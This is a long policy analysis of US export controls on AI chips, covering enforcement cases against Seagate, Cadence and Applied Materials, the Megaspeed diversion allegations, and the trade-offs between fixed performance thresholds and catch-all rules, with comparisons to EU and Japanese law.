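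Seagate had good reason to check its interpretation that its drives were not subject to the EAR. Only two other companies could make hard drives, and both had publicly stopped selling to Huawei. In January 2021 a supplier warned Seagate that products made with its machines could need a licence if they went to Huawei. Seagate kept shipping for another eight months and sold about 7.4 million drives in all. Export Compliance Daily reported that Seagate still maintained its interpretation in a securities filing in October 2022. It admitted the violations when it settled in April 2023.

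The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023) describes the fine as the largest standalone administrative penalty in the bureau's history and more than twice Seagate's estimated net profit from the sales. Seagate is paying it in quarterly instalments of $15 million over five years. A fine of about twice the profit deters a company that thinks it will probably be caught, but a company that puts its chance of being caught well below one half can still expect to profit, at least before counting legal costs and damage to its reputation.

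### Cadence and the customer with another name

After BIS listed the National University of Defense Technology in February 2015, Cadence's subsidiary in Shanghai kept selling to the university, which used the alias "Central South CAD Center". BIS did not add that alias to the university's entry until June 2022, so until then an exporter that checked only the customer's name against the list would have found no match.

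But Cadence had much more than a name. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* describes what employees in several departments knew:

- **Sales.** Staff had prepared training invitations for the customer's engineers and addressed them to the university's School of Computer. They also wrote to some of the engineers at university email addresses.
- **Technical support.** Engineers supervised an installation on the university's campus, and one technician described the site as a "military based campus".
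- **Management.** A vice president wrote in August 2016 that the customer designed chips for the Tianhe supercomputer.
- **Finance.** A credit manager reported in April 2020 that there was almost nothing about the company online. Cadence then exported another $15.6 million worth of goods to it.

The customer's address in Cadence's database, 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, did not exist. The university had a campus address at 54 Deya Road.

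Some employees also hid the customer's connection to the university. According to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence's export control officer told colleagues on the day of the listing that sales to the university would need licences. Three months later, the head of sales in China asked colleagues to use the alias in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters. Employees in China withheld information about the customer from compliance staff, and those who made the sales earned commission on them.

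In September 2020 Cadence's US lawyers found the red flags and stopped the sales. They had tightened their checks because BIS had extended its military end-user rule that year, so a change in one catch-all rule helped uncover violations of another. Cadence then agreed to move the customer's contracts to the chip designer Phytium, which was not yet on the Entity List, although employees described the two as the same customer. BIS treated this as a breach of General Prohibition 10 because Cadence had reason to know that the university had received the software and designs unlawfully.

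Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* reads the Cadence case as proof that an exporter can be liable even if the government cannot show actual knowledge. It also sees the settlement as a response to members of Congress who criticised BIS in late 2024 for not using the full definition of knowledge. BIS charged Cadence with having "reason to know", including awareness of a high probability. But the evidence was stronger than that standard requires, because employees had written down who the customer was. It is less clear whether BIS could win against a company whose only warning signs were an odd address and a customer with no website.

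BIS charged Cadence with 61 violations, including 56 sales and loans to the alias. Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay nearly $118 million in criminal penalties. BIS and the Justice Department each counted part of the payment to the other towards its own penalty, so the total was just over $140.6 million, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025).

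Most of what Cadence sold fell under low-level entries that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, and some was EAR99. The case is therefore a useful precedent for chips below the AI thresholds. If the university ordered Chip A under another name, and the maker's engineers installed it on the same campus, BIS could rely on much the same evidence.

### Applied Materials and the letter

BIS warned Applied Materials directly on 25 September 2020, in an is-informed letter that required a licence to supply SMIC with certain items. Before the letter, the company could send most of its machines to SMIC without a licence. In December BIS added SMIC to the Entity List. The goods at issue were parts of ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties.

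The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes how the company responded to the letter. Applied Materials had already planned to move part of its production for SMIC to South Korea, and it sped up the move because of the letter. Its Massachusetts factory built part of the equipment and shipped it with the remaining parts to a Korean subsidiary, which finished and tested the equipment and sent it to China.

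The company's trade compliance team believed this work "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product not subject to the EAR. That test belongs to customs law and does not appear in the EAR. BIS concluded that the equipment was still of US origin because production had begun in the United States and virtually all the parts came from there. The same reasoning would probably apply if Chip A's maker began production in California and had the chips finished in Canada for a customer on the Entity List.

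The letter stopped direct unlicensed shipments from Massachusetts, but SMIC still received the equipment. Applied Materials had applied for licences and feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors while the applications were pending. It estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year. Between March 2021 and June 2022, Applied Materials made 54 unlicensed shipments, and BIS also charged it with attempting two more.

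Applied Materials' $252 million penalty was exactly twice the value of the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) calls this the legal maximum and the agency's second-highest penalty ever. BIS also imposed a three-year export ban, but suspended it on condition that the company pay the penalty and complete two audits. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that the company said the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their inquiries without taking action. A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation, which is hard to prove when a company has misread the law.

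### Mistakes about the law and mistakes about the customer

BIS charged Seagate and Applied Materials under section 764.2(a) of the EAR, which forbids exports without a required licence. An exporter can violate this section without realising it. Knowledge matters only if the rule that creates the licence requirement mentions it. The Huawei rule does mention knowledge, but Seagate plainly knew it was selling to Huawei. BIS charged most of the Cadence violations under section 764.2(e), which covers acting with knowledge of a violation.

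An exporter may need to know very little to violate the controls when its customer is on the Entity List. In a smaller case, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that the Chinese subsidiary of Exyte, a German engineering company, had transferred items to SMIC's Beijing subsidiary without noticing that it needed a licence. BIS attributed the oversight to inadequate compliance controls.

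These cases provide much stronger support for rules that name a buyer than for rules about use. Investigators could prove who the customer was from contracts, emails and shipping documents, nearly all of which the sellers held. BIS did not have to show in any of the cases what the buyer did with the goods after delivery. To show that, it would need evidence from inside a Chinese data centre or laboratory, or a seller's written record of the customer's plans.

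The cases also say little about a seller whose customer has deceived it, as Sophgo may have deceived TSMC.

### The allegations against Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out cloud computing power for AI, was one of Nvidia's larger customers. US investigators suspect that it passed advanced Nvidia chips to China. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the company has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law.

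EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts Megaspeed's reported purchases since 2023 at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, including more than 136,000 GPUs. Until November 2026, an exporter generally needed no licence to send such chips to a Singaporean company without a Chinese parent. Whether Nvidia had to do more therefore depended largely on what it knew about who owned Megaspeed and where the chips would end up.

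Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia says it chose to stop selling to Megaspeed in June. The dates suggest the request may have prompted the decision, but they do not show what Nvidia's staff knew or missed in the two years before.

The Justice Department has taken over the Megaspeed investigation from the Commerce Department. *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing the New York Times, reported that Justice had asked Commerce for the case. In November, the two departments confirmed that Justice was leading a criminal investigation, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). News reports up to the start of December mention no charges against the company.

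On 23 November the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed to the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The rule names six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*). Exporters now need a licence to send any of the seven an item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not state that any diversion had taken place.

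BIS could therefore restrict Megaspeed without proving what happened to the GPUs. Because of the entry, the maker of Chip A also needs a licence to sell to Megaspeed, even though the chip's score is below every limit. But the listing came about 17 months after Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company. The listing stops new purchases from other suppliers and can make spare parts and updates harder to obtain, but it does not recover chips the company already has.

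The criminal case may be hard to prove, because a Chinese company could use chips in Malaysia over the internet without anyone moving them. Renting out computing power this way was often lawful before section 744.24 took effect in November 2026. Prosecutors would probably have to show that chips physically went to China, or that someone lied about the buyer or its owners.

Officials also disagreed about why the listing took so long. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four departments had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but that "commerce has the pen". The other departments can outvote Commerce on a new entry, but BIS still has to write and publish the rule. Faisal, citing Reuters, reported that Megaspeed was the first addition since October 2025, which means exporters got no new names from the list for about a year.

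The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the five-country licence requirement in its November rule by citing a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Officials can now review many sales of listed chips to these countries before the chips ship, without waiting for the seller to become suspicious.

### Listed universities and estimates of diverted chips

Chinese universities on the Entity List have obtained Nvidia chips in much smaller numbers. In January 2024 Reuters reported on more than 100 public tenders in which Chinese state bodies had bought Nvidia's A100 chips after the United States restricted them. The Harbin Institute of Technology bought six in May 2023 to train a deep learning model, and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China bought one in December 2022. Both universities were on the Entity List at the time.

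Neither Nvidia nor its approved retailers were among the suppliers Reuters identified, and some of the chips may have entered China before the restrictions, so not every purchase was evidence of an illegal export. The records do show how quickly a manufacturer can lose track of its products. Nvidia could have learned of the sale to Harbin from a public tender, but only after another company had the chips and was ready to sell them.

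Researchers have to infer the number of smuggled chips from reported deals, resale offers and trade data, which overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, so their estimates vary widely. In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

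The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Megaspeed reportedly paid an average of about $35,000 per GPU. At that price, $1 billion buys about 29,000 chips, or roughly 115,000 a year at the same pace. The true number would be lower if Chinese buyers paid a large mark-up, and higher if the newspaper missed many sales. This rough estimate is close to Grunewald and Fist's median, although the two cover different periods.

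Findings about one large customer, Megaspeed, could considerably change estimates of GPU smuggling. Its reported purchases since 2023 nearly equal the median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. If investigators found that a tenth of those GPUs had gone to China, that would be about 13,600, more than the low end of the estimated range for the whole country. If they found that none had, some of the higher estimates would look less plausible.

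These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that an Indonesian data centre was installing about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. The arrangement was apparently lawful at the time, so a smuggling estimate would not include these chips, although INF Tech could use them for much the same work as chips in Shanghai.

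### How much BIS can check

BIS has fewer than 600 employees to write the rules, review licence applications and investigate violations for every kind of dual-use product. Its budget stayed at about $191 million a year from 2023 to 2025. For fiscal year 2026 the administration asked for $303 million and Congress provided $235 million, 23 per cent more than the year before.

BIS officers abroad carry out end-use checks, visiting buyers to confirm that the goods are there and are being used as promised. BIS carried out about 1,500 checks worldwide in 2023, and these also covered machine tools, aircraft parts and many other products. It has only about a dozen export control officers abroad. In early 2025 a single officer was reportedly responsible for South-East Asia and Australasia, a region that included Megaspeed and many of the data centres that serve Chinese customers.

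A visit to a large data centre can cover thousands of chips, so 1,500 checks could cover much of the hardware if BIS chose the sites well. To choose well, BIS needs to know who bought the chips. A licence application gives it the buyer's name and the stated use in advance. If the chips need no licence, BIS has to start from shipping records, tips or intelligence, so it is less likely to check unlisted chips.

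BIS needs the Chinese commerce ministry's agreement to inspect a site in China. For a long period before 2022, the ministry allowed almost no checks. In October 2022, BIS announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, it would put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to that company more difficult. After another 60 days, it would start moving the company to the Entity List. The threat led China to allow more inspections, and BIS took dozens of companies off the Unverified List. But China still decides when an inspector can visit, and the delay gives a buyer time to prepare.

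### From GPUs to new kinds of chip

BIS and the Justice Department appear to have published no penalty for exporting a photonic, analog or spiking AI chip. Prosecutors have obtained convictions in cases about conventional GPUs. In October 2025 a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Any conclusion about enforcement against exports of novel accelerators is therefore an inference from cases about other products.

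GPUs are easier to recognise than optical processors. A freight forwarder who sees "H100" on an invoice can find out in seconds that the chip needs a licence for China. If the invoice describes Chip A as an optical processor, the forwarder would need its bit length and peak speed to find out that it needs no licence for an ordinary buyer. The buyer's name would be easier to check, because compliance staff compare it with the Entity List in the same way for every product.

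GPU sales also leave more evidence. Journalists look for the model names in Chinese tenders, and analysts compare Nvidia's sales with the number of chips in known data centres. Competitors' behaviour can also be evidence. Seagate's sales to Huawei stood out because the only two other makers of hard drives had stopped supplying it. If only one company sells a chip like Chip A, there would be no competitor whose behaviour could show that its sales were unusual.

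The small market for novel accelerators could make them easier to control. BIS could ask a dozen American makers of photonic chips for their customer lists, which would take far less work than tracing GPUs through hundreds of resellers. Customers would also find it harder to buy the chips anonymously, because early buyers usually need help from the maker's engineers. A standard GPU runs widely available software, so a buyer can get one from a reseller and use it without speaking to Nvidia.

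The Cadence case is a reason for caution about this advantage. Cadence's technicians had been on the university's campus and its sales staff knew the customer well, but its lawyers took more than five years to put the facts together. In a start-up with 50 employees, the person who handles export compliance might sit next to the engineers who visit the customer, which would make it harder to hide the customer's identity. But that person may have other duties and no experience of export law.

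A start-up may also find it harder to give up a sale. The $1 billion that Applied Materials feared losing was about 4 per cent of its 2022 revenue of about $25.8 billion. One Chinese data centre could account for half of a chip start-up's revenue. The start-up could lose its next round of funding if it got an unwelcome answer about the customer's plans, so its managers have a reason not to ask.

Penalties may come too late to affect such a company. The fastest of the three large settlements came 2 years and 8 months after the first violation, and the Cadence settlement took almost ten years. By then, a photonic start-up could have replaced its first product, sold itself to a larger company or gone out of business. BIS can act sooner by sending the maker a letter or putting the buyer on the Entity List, but only if it learns about the sale while the company is still shipping.

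## Precise thresholds or broad catch-alls

BIS could try to control more novel accelerators by writing better numbers, or it could rely more heavily on rules about uses and buyers. The case for numbers runs as follows:

1. Exporters follow a control more reliably if they can tell before a sale whether it applies.
2. An exporter can work out a chip's TPP from its own datasheet, but it cannot see what a buyer will do with the chip.
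3. A threshold therefore stops more forbidden sales for each dollar that exporters spend on compliance.

The case for catch-alls starts from the behaviour of designers and buyers:

1. Any published number leaves some useful chips below it.
2. Designers and buyers who know the number have a reason to turn to those chips.
3. BIS therefore needs rules that do not depend on the number.

Both arguments can be right, and the H20 is good evidence for the second. The disagreement is about how much dangerous trade takes place below the limit and how much it costs to find that trade among the harmless sales.

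Numerical thresholds also go out of date. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary of the rule by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that when BIS revised its chip limits in October 2023, the press expected further updates at least annually. A ban on knowingly supplying a missile programme does not need revising when chips get faster.

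### How often the question comes up

Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard, analysed this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Lawmakers decide what a rule forbids before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard forbids afterwards, so drivers have to predict the court's decision.

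A rule usually costs more to write because somebody has to study the problem first, while a standard usually costs more to apply because people have to work out what it means in each case. If *F* is the extra cost of writing the rule, and *s* and *r* are the costs of applying the standard and the rule to one case, the rule is cheaper overall once the number of cases exceeds *F* ÷ (*s* − *r*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that BIS would have to spend $3 million to develop a reliable performance measure for photonic, analog and spiking chips. With the measure, an exporter would spend $3,000 to check each sale. Without it, the exporter would spend $15,000 on lawyers and engineers. The measure would save $12,000 a sale and recover its development cost after 250 sales. At 40 sales a year, that would take more than six years, and BIS would probably have had to revise the measure by then. Conventional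 GPUs would reach 250 sales much sooner.

Kaplow's analysis therefore favours a standard for novel accelerators while they remain rare. But the choice depends on how often the same legal question recurs, and one sale can raise several questions. A company that sells Chip A, the photonic accelerator, to 40 buyers has to classify the chip once and judge the end use 40 times. Some of those buyers also order servers, lasers and test equipment from other companies, which have to judge the same buyers again. Naming a dangerous buyer on the Entity List can therefore be worthwhile for BIS even if that buyer has ordered only one unusual chip.

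Standards normally become clearer as courts decide cases and publish their reasons. This happens slowly in export control because most companies settle and BIS gives many of its answers privately, so the maker of Chip A cannot look up how a court treated an earlier photonic chip.

Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from complexity. A rule can be precise and still hard to follow. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million because two of its subsidiaries had supplied Huawei with sensors and automotive software without the licences that a foreign direct product rule required. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS found that Bosch's small team for US export controls had lacked the expertise and resources to handle the rule when it appeared in 2020. Bosch knew who its customer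 was, so the hard part was tracing which American technology its factory equipment was derived from.

### An illustration of false alarms

The burden of a catch-all depends heavily on how rare forbidden sales are. In an illustration with invented figures, exporters make 10,000 shipments, 10 of them for a forbidden use. Their screening catches 90 per cent of the forbidden shipments and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

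The screening flags 9 of the 10 forbidden shipments and about 500, or 5 per cent, of the 9,990 lawful ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged shipments are therefore forbidden, even though the screening classifies most shipments correctly. If each flag takes two working days to investigate, exporters spend about 1,000 working days to find nine forbidden shipments.

A maker of novel accelerators might have only 40 buyers. The table shows average results for such a company under different assumptions, counted by buyer rather than by shipment.

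| Case | Forbidden | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 shipments | 10 | 9 | about 500 | about 1 in 57 |
| 40 buyers, forbidden uses equally rare | 0.04 | 0.036 | 2 | about 1 in 57 |
| 40 buyers, one of them forbidden | 1 | 0.9 | about 2 | about 1 in 3 |
| The same, but half of lawful buyers flagged | 1 | 0.9 | about 20 | about 1 in 23 |

If forbidden uses are as rare among the 40 buyers as among the 10,000 shipments, each flag is just as likely to be a false alarm. But there are only two flags, so the maker can send an engineer to visit both customers. The flags become more reliable only if a larger share of the buyers are dangerous. That is plausible for a chip that needs no licence, because it appeals to buyers who cannot get an H100.

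Failure is also more abrupt in a small market. An industry that misses one forbidden shipment in ten still stops the other nine, but if there is only one forbidden buyer, the same error rate means a 10 per cent chance of stopping nothing, and that buyer may order a thousand chips.

The last row of the table describes a real danger for new products, because ordinary warning signs can fit nearly all of their customers. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) lists 35 questions to help companies recognise suspicious orders. The first questions are whether the product is still in development or has few domestic customers, and whether it is technically superior to established competitors. Chip A's maker would hope to answer yes to both for every order, so the answers would not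 help it tell one buyer from another.

False alarms also affect small sales more than large ones. If resolving a flag costs $10,000, a company will pay that to save a $2 million order from a data centre, but it may drop a university's $20,000 order for a test board. A catch-all can therefore deter harmless experiments while the company goes ahead with the larger sale, where an error of judgement would matter most.

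### Why companies ask for clear limits

Chip companies have pressed BIS for more detailed guidance, partly because uncertain cases can lead to licence applications, which they say involve long waits.

CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed exporters through three trade associations between January and March 2026 and received 31 substantive responses. Of the companies that answered the question, 56 per cent reported an average wait of more than 180 days, compared with a general legal limit of 90 days. More than half had lost business because of delays. Some had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to learn the status of an application, an expense start-ups can seldom afford.

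BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives a very different figure, an average of 62 days for about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025. Both may be accurate, because the official average includes many routine applications and most of the companies in the survey were large semiconductor firms. Companies with bad experiences may also have been more likely to respond. But the survey's figure is probably closer to the wait that a seller of AI chips to China would face. Exporters for which China was a primary market reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others.

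Other evidence supports the complaint. A Microsoft trade lawyer said at a BIS advisory committee meeting in June 2025 that licensing had "basically ground to a halt" over the previous six months, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still Discussing Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025). The US-China Business Council (2026), which represents American companies that trade with China, found that 31 per cent of respondents had licences pending for one to two years.

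Slow licensing makes a clear limit more valuable, because a company whose chip is safely below the limit can ship it to an ordinary buyer straight away, while one that needs BIS to judge the buyer has to wait. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) makes the related argument that the affiliates rule's research and licensing requirements fell especially heavily on small and medium-sized companies without sophisticated compliance programmes.

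The main objection to a precise threshold is that companies can design products to fall just outside it. In the CSIS survey, 20 per cent of respondents were restructuring their business to avoid items under certain control list entries. Some may only have dropped a product line, but others may have redesigned products to escape an entry. Companies can answer that this is how a limit is supposed to work, and that if a chip just below it is dangerous, BIS set the limit in the wrong place. That answer holds when the limit measures what makes the chip useful, but it fails for the H20, because no limit applied to its most useful feature, its memory speed.

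Companies that ask for clearer controls often also want narrower ones. One commenter, for example, wanted EAR99 items left out of the China-focused rules. This exclusion would have been clear, but it would also have let a supercomputer laboratory on the Entity List buy more foreign-made parts.

### Why some researchers want broader controls

*For Export Controls on AI, Don't Forget the "Catch-All" Basics* (Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2023), by Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf, argues for more attention to catch-all controls. Wolf previously ran export administration at the Commerce Department. They point out that the government can control uses, buyers and the activities of US persons without first describing a technology on a list. This helps when officials know what they want to prevent but engineers have not agreed on how to measure the device.

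The EAR require an exporter to investigate only when there is a red flag. This is the best reply to the objection that an exporter cannot see the use and, as the illustration suggests, might have to investigate many innocent buyers. A catch-all should therefore impose little burden when the customer is known and open about its work. In practice, the burden depends on how companies react to the risk of a penalty. A cautious bank, insurer or freight forwarder may refuse business that the law allows, and the seller cannot overrule it.

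Controls can also be both broad and clear. In October 2025 the House of Representatives' select committee on China called for countrywide controls on chipmaking equipment instead of bans on particular Chinese companies. An exporter could follow these controls without guessing anything about the buyer. In Kaplow's terms they are still rules, because lawmakers decide their content in advance.

BIS could similarly require a licence to send any AI accelerator to China, whatever its TPP. This would cover Chip A and also Chip C, the spiking chip that has no agreed TPP. But BIS would have to define "AI accelerator". Most modern phones and many cameras and cars contain a processor for neural networks. A definition that excluded these processors would probably refer to speed, memory or the intended market, which would give designers a new limit to work around.

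### The argument for leaving immature hardware alone

BIS has considered early controls on this kind of hardware before. In November 2018 it asked for comments on 14 categories of emerging technology that might need controls. The list included AI chipsets and memory-centric logic, a term that could cover Chip B, the analog in-memory chip. In January 2019, associations of American universities responded that BIS should keep any controls narrow and protect fundamental research.

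A control on a new kind of chip could affect a university research group that never ships anything. University laboratories employ many foreign students, and under the EAR, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. The best reply to this concern is that the EAR already exclude published research and the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. These exclusions protect most academic papers, but not the test boards a laboratory sends to a partner abroad or a company's confidential design files.

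Japan's trade ministry, METI, announced a broader catch-all in *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Foreign Exchange* (2025) and later revised its guidance for academic and research institutions to explain the change. Issuing guidance is much easier for a government than creating a new exemption, though the institutions still have to apply the guidance.

Some critics also fear that early controls push production abroad, and they usually cite commercial satellites as the precedent. In 1999 the United States moved them to its stricter list of military goods. A European manufacturer then sold satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and China launched some of them. In 2013 Congress allowed the government to return most satellites to the civilian list. The American share of the market had fallen by then, but a slump in demand and improved European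 products had contributed to the decline along with the controls.

Makers of novel accelerators could probably move more easily than satellite companies, because they own few factories and rivals already exist elsewhere. Q.ANT in Germany sells photonic processors, and Innatera in the Netherlands makes spiking chips. In the CSIS survey, 88 per cent of respondents said that foreign competitors made products comparable to theirs. But waiting also has a drawback, because a licence requirement cannot bring back a thousand chips that are already in a data centre in Shenzhen.

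### Catch-alls in Europe and Japan

A chip that a German or Japanese company makes without enough American technology may be outside the EAR, but it is still subject to German or Japanese law. These laws also have catch-alls, which differ in what the exporter has to know and who then decides.

| Law | What the exporter has to know | What the exporter must do |
|---|---|---|
| EAR | the forbidden use, or a high probability of it | get a licence |
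| EU, Article 4 | that the buyer intends a listed use | notify the authority, which decides |
| Japan, high-risk unlisted items | a weapons use, or reasons for concern about the buyer | apply for a licence |
| Wassenaar understanding of 2003 | that the buyer intends a military use in an embargoed country | notify the authority, which decides |

All of them also let officials impose a licence requirement by informing the exporter of a risk.

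Article 4 of the European Union's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021) covers unlisted items for weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that can deliver them, whatever the destination. It also covers unlisted items for certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods. An exporter that is aware of such a use must tell its national authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence when an exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use.

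The regulation defines military use mainly as building an item into listed military goods, or using equipment to develop, produce or maintain them. A photonic chip inside a missile clearly qualifies, but the same chip in an army data centre that analyses satellite images may not. It is also not certain how the military part of Article 4 applies to China, because European leaders declared the 1989 arms embargo, while the regulation refers to embargoes imposed by a decision or common position of the EU's Council, or by certain other international bodies. A company planning such a sale should ask its national authority how it interprets the text.

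Since 2021, EU member states have also been able to use each other's control lists. According to Bird & Bird's *New EU Export Controls*, one member state can require a licence for an item on another's national list, and the exporter has no duty of its own to investigate. If the Netherlands added a new type of chip to its list, Germany could tell a German exporter that it needs a licence for that chip. This spreads the work of describing new technology across governments, but the exporter doesn't need a licence until the Netherlands has listed the chip and Germany has notified the exporter.

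Japan's reform took effect on 9 October 2025. METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) explains that Japanese machine tools and electronic components had turned up in Russian weapons production. METI divided unlisted goods into a higher-risk group, which includes integrated circuits, and the rest. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025), a Japanese law firm, calls the higher-risk goods "core items". An exporter sending a core item to China must check the use and the buyer at the time of shipment, and needs a licence if either raises the specified concerns about conventional weapons.

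According to Baker McKenzie's *Updates Regarding Export Controls and Sanctions Against the Russian Federation, etc*, the exporter decides for itself whether there is a significant risk, so Japan leaves more of the judgement to the seller than Article 4 does. METI offers some help with a list of foreign users, and it requires an application for a sale to a listed user unless it is evident that the user will not use the goods for weapons. This is more flexible than the American Entity List, under which a harmless purpose makes no difference, but the exporter has to be very confident before relying on the exception.

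METI can also send an exporter a notice about a sale to one of 27 trusted countries, called Group A, if it suspects the goods will be sent on to another country. Before the reform, METI could not have sent this notice if a front company in Germany had been buying an unlisted Japanese chip.

**The Wassenaar understanding.** In 2003 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports of unlisted dual-use items intended for military use in countries under certain arms embargoes. The understanding is a political commitment, and each member defines military use for itself. The suggested definition covers any use in conjunction with an item on the member's military list, which is somewhat broader than the European wording.

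These differences affect which company can make a sale. Suppose a Chinese company orders a photonic chip and its engineers ask suspicious questions about radar. An American maker that becomes aware of a high probability of a forbidden use must stop until it has a licence. A German maker in the same position may not yet be "aware" that the buyer intends such a use, so it may have no duty even to notify the authority. A broad American catch-all can lose its effect if the buyer orders from a maker in another country.

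### A temporary place on the control list

BIS has some tools that fall between a fixed threshold and a catch-all. One is a series for unlisted items that includes the code 0A521. BIS created it in 2012 under the name 0Y521. *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs for Emerging Technologies*, a summary by the law firm Arent Fox, said the series made it easier for BIS to "Control First, Ponder Later".

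BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012) confirms that an unlisted item remains EAR99 until BIS publishes a rule that describes it, and that exporters have no duty to ask whether the item belongs in the series. The government has no deadline for noticing an item or agreeing on a description.

After publication, the control works as follows:

1. Exporters need a licence for every country except Canada, and BIS reviews applications case by case.
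2. During the first year, the government looks for a permanent classification or proposes a control to the relevant international group.
3. If it has made such a proposal, it can extend the temporary control for up to two more years, one year at a time.
4. The Under Secretary in charge of BIS can extend it further for national security or foreign policy reasons.
5. If nobody extends or replaces the control, the item becomes EAR99 again.

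A 0Y521 entry binds every exporter, unlike an is-informed letter. It would suit Chip C because it needs no performance figure. But it affects sales to allies from the first day, so a photonic start-up would need a licence even for a customer in Germany. Exporters cannot use the normal appeals process to challenge the classification.

When BIS asked for comments on the idea in 2011, some companies worried that the agency would overuse the series. BIS answered that it did not expect to add many items, and it has not. As of June 2026, BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, where the descriptions appear, listed only an epoxy that hides components from X-rays and a type of software for analysing geospatial images. Neither entry was for a chip, and both had passed their end dates, in 2016 and 2023.

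The software entry is still a useful model for AI hardware, because BIS described what the program did instead of how fast it ran. The entry covered only programs that let users mark objects in images, train a neural network on them and then find similar objects. BIS could likewise describe a photonic chip by how it computes and what it is for. But if the description were too narrow, a small design change would take the chip outside it.

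Replacing a temporary control with a permanent one can take well over a year. In August 2016, BIS used the series to temporarily control targets that produce tritium, a material for nuclear weapons. According to BIS, the government proposed a permanent control to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an international export control body, within a year. The permanent US control followed in April 2018, about 20 months after the temporary one. Agreement on a chip could take much longer, because the proposal would probably go to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus and includes Russia.

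### Asking BIS for an answer

An exporter can instead ask BIS to classify its product. It sends technical details with either a recommended classification or an explanation of why it could not reach one. *§ 750.2 Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* commits BIS to answering within 14 calendar days. Chip B's maker would learn whether the chip's planar silicon keeps it out of 3A090, but not whether a particular buyer is acceptable. BIS also warns that a classification is not evidence that the item is subject to the EAR.

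An exporter with a question about a planned sale can request an advisory opinion, which BIS should give within 30 days. A company could ask, for example, whether a cluster of 18,000 Chip As counts as a supercomputer. Export Compliance Daily reported that a BIS official at the June 2025 meeting denied that the agency had stopped issuing these opinions but admitted to delays. The law does not generally forbid the company to sell while it waits, unless it has an unresolved red flag.

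Language models could speed up some of this work. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, a 2026 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that BIS test them on classification requests. In a small trial, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly combined different parts of the EAR and recognised an Nvidia board from a picture. The institute admits that the trial was too simple to show reliability, and that the products companies need classified are usually rare or ambiguous. Language models would also not solve the problem of Chip C, because the regulations do not say how to count its operations. An official has to choose a counting method before a person or a model can apply it.

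The more basic weakness is that a company may not want to ask BIS for a classification. If it can plausibly classify its chip as unrestricted, asking would reveal the product to BIS and risk an unfavourable answer. Companies are more likely to ask when an investor, a freight forwarder or a large customer insists on an official classification.

### Red flags and advance notice

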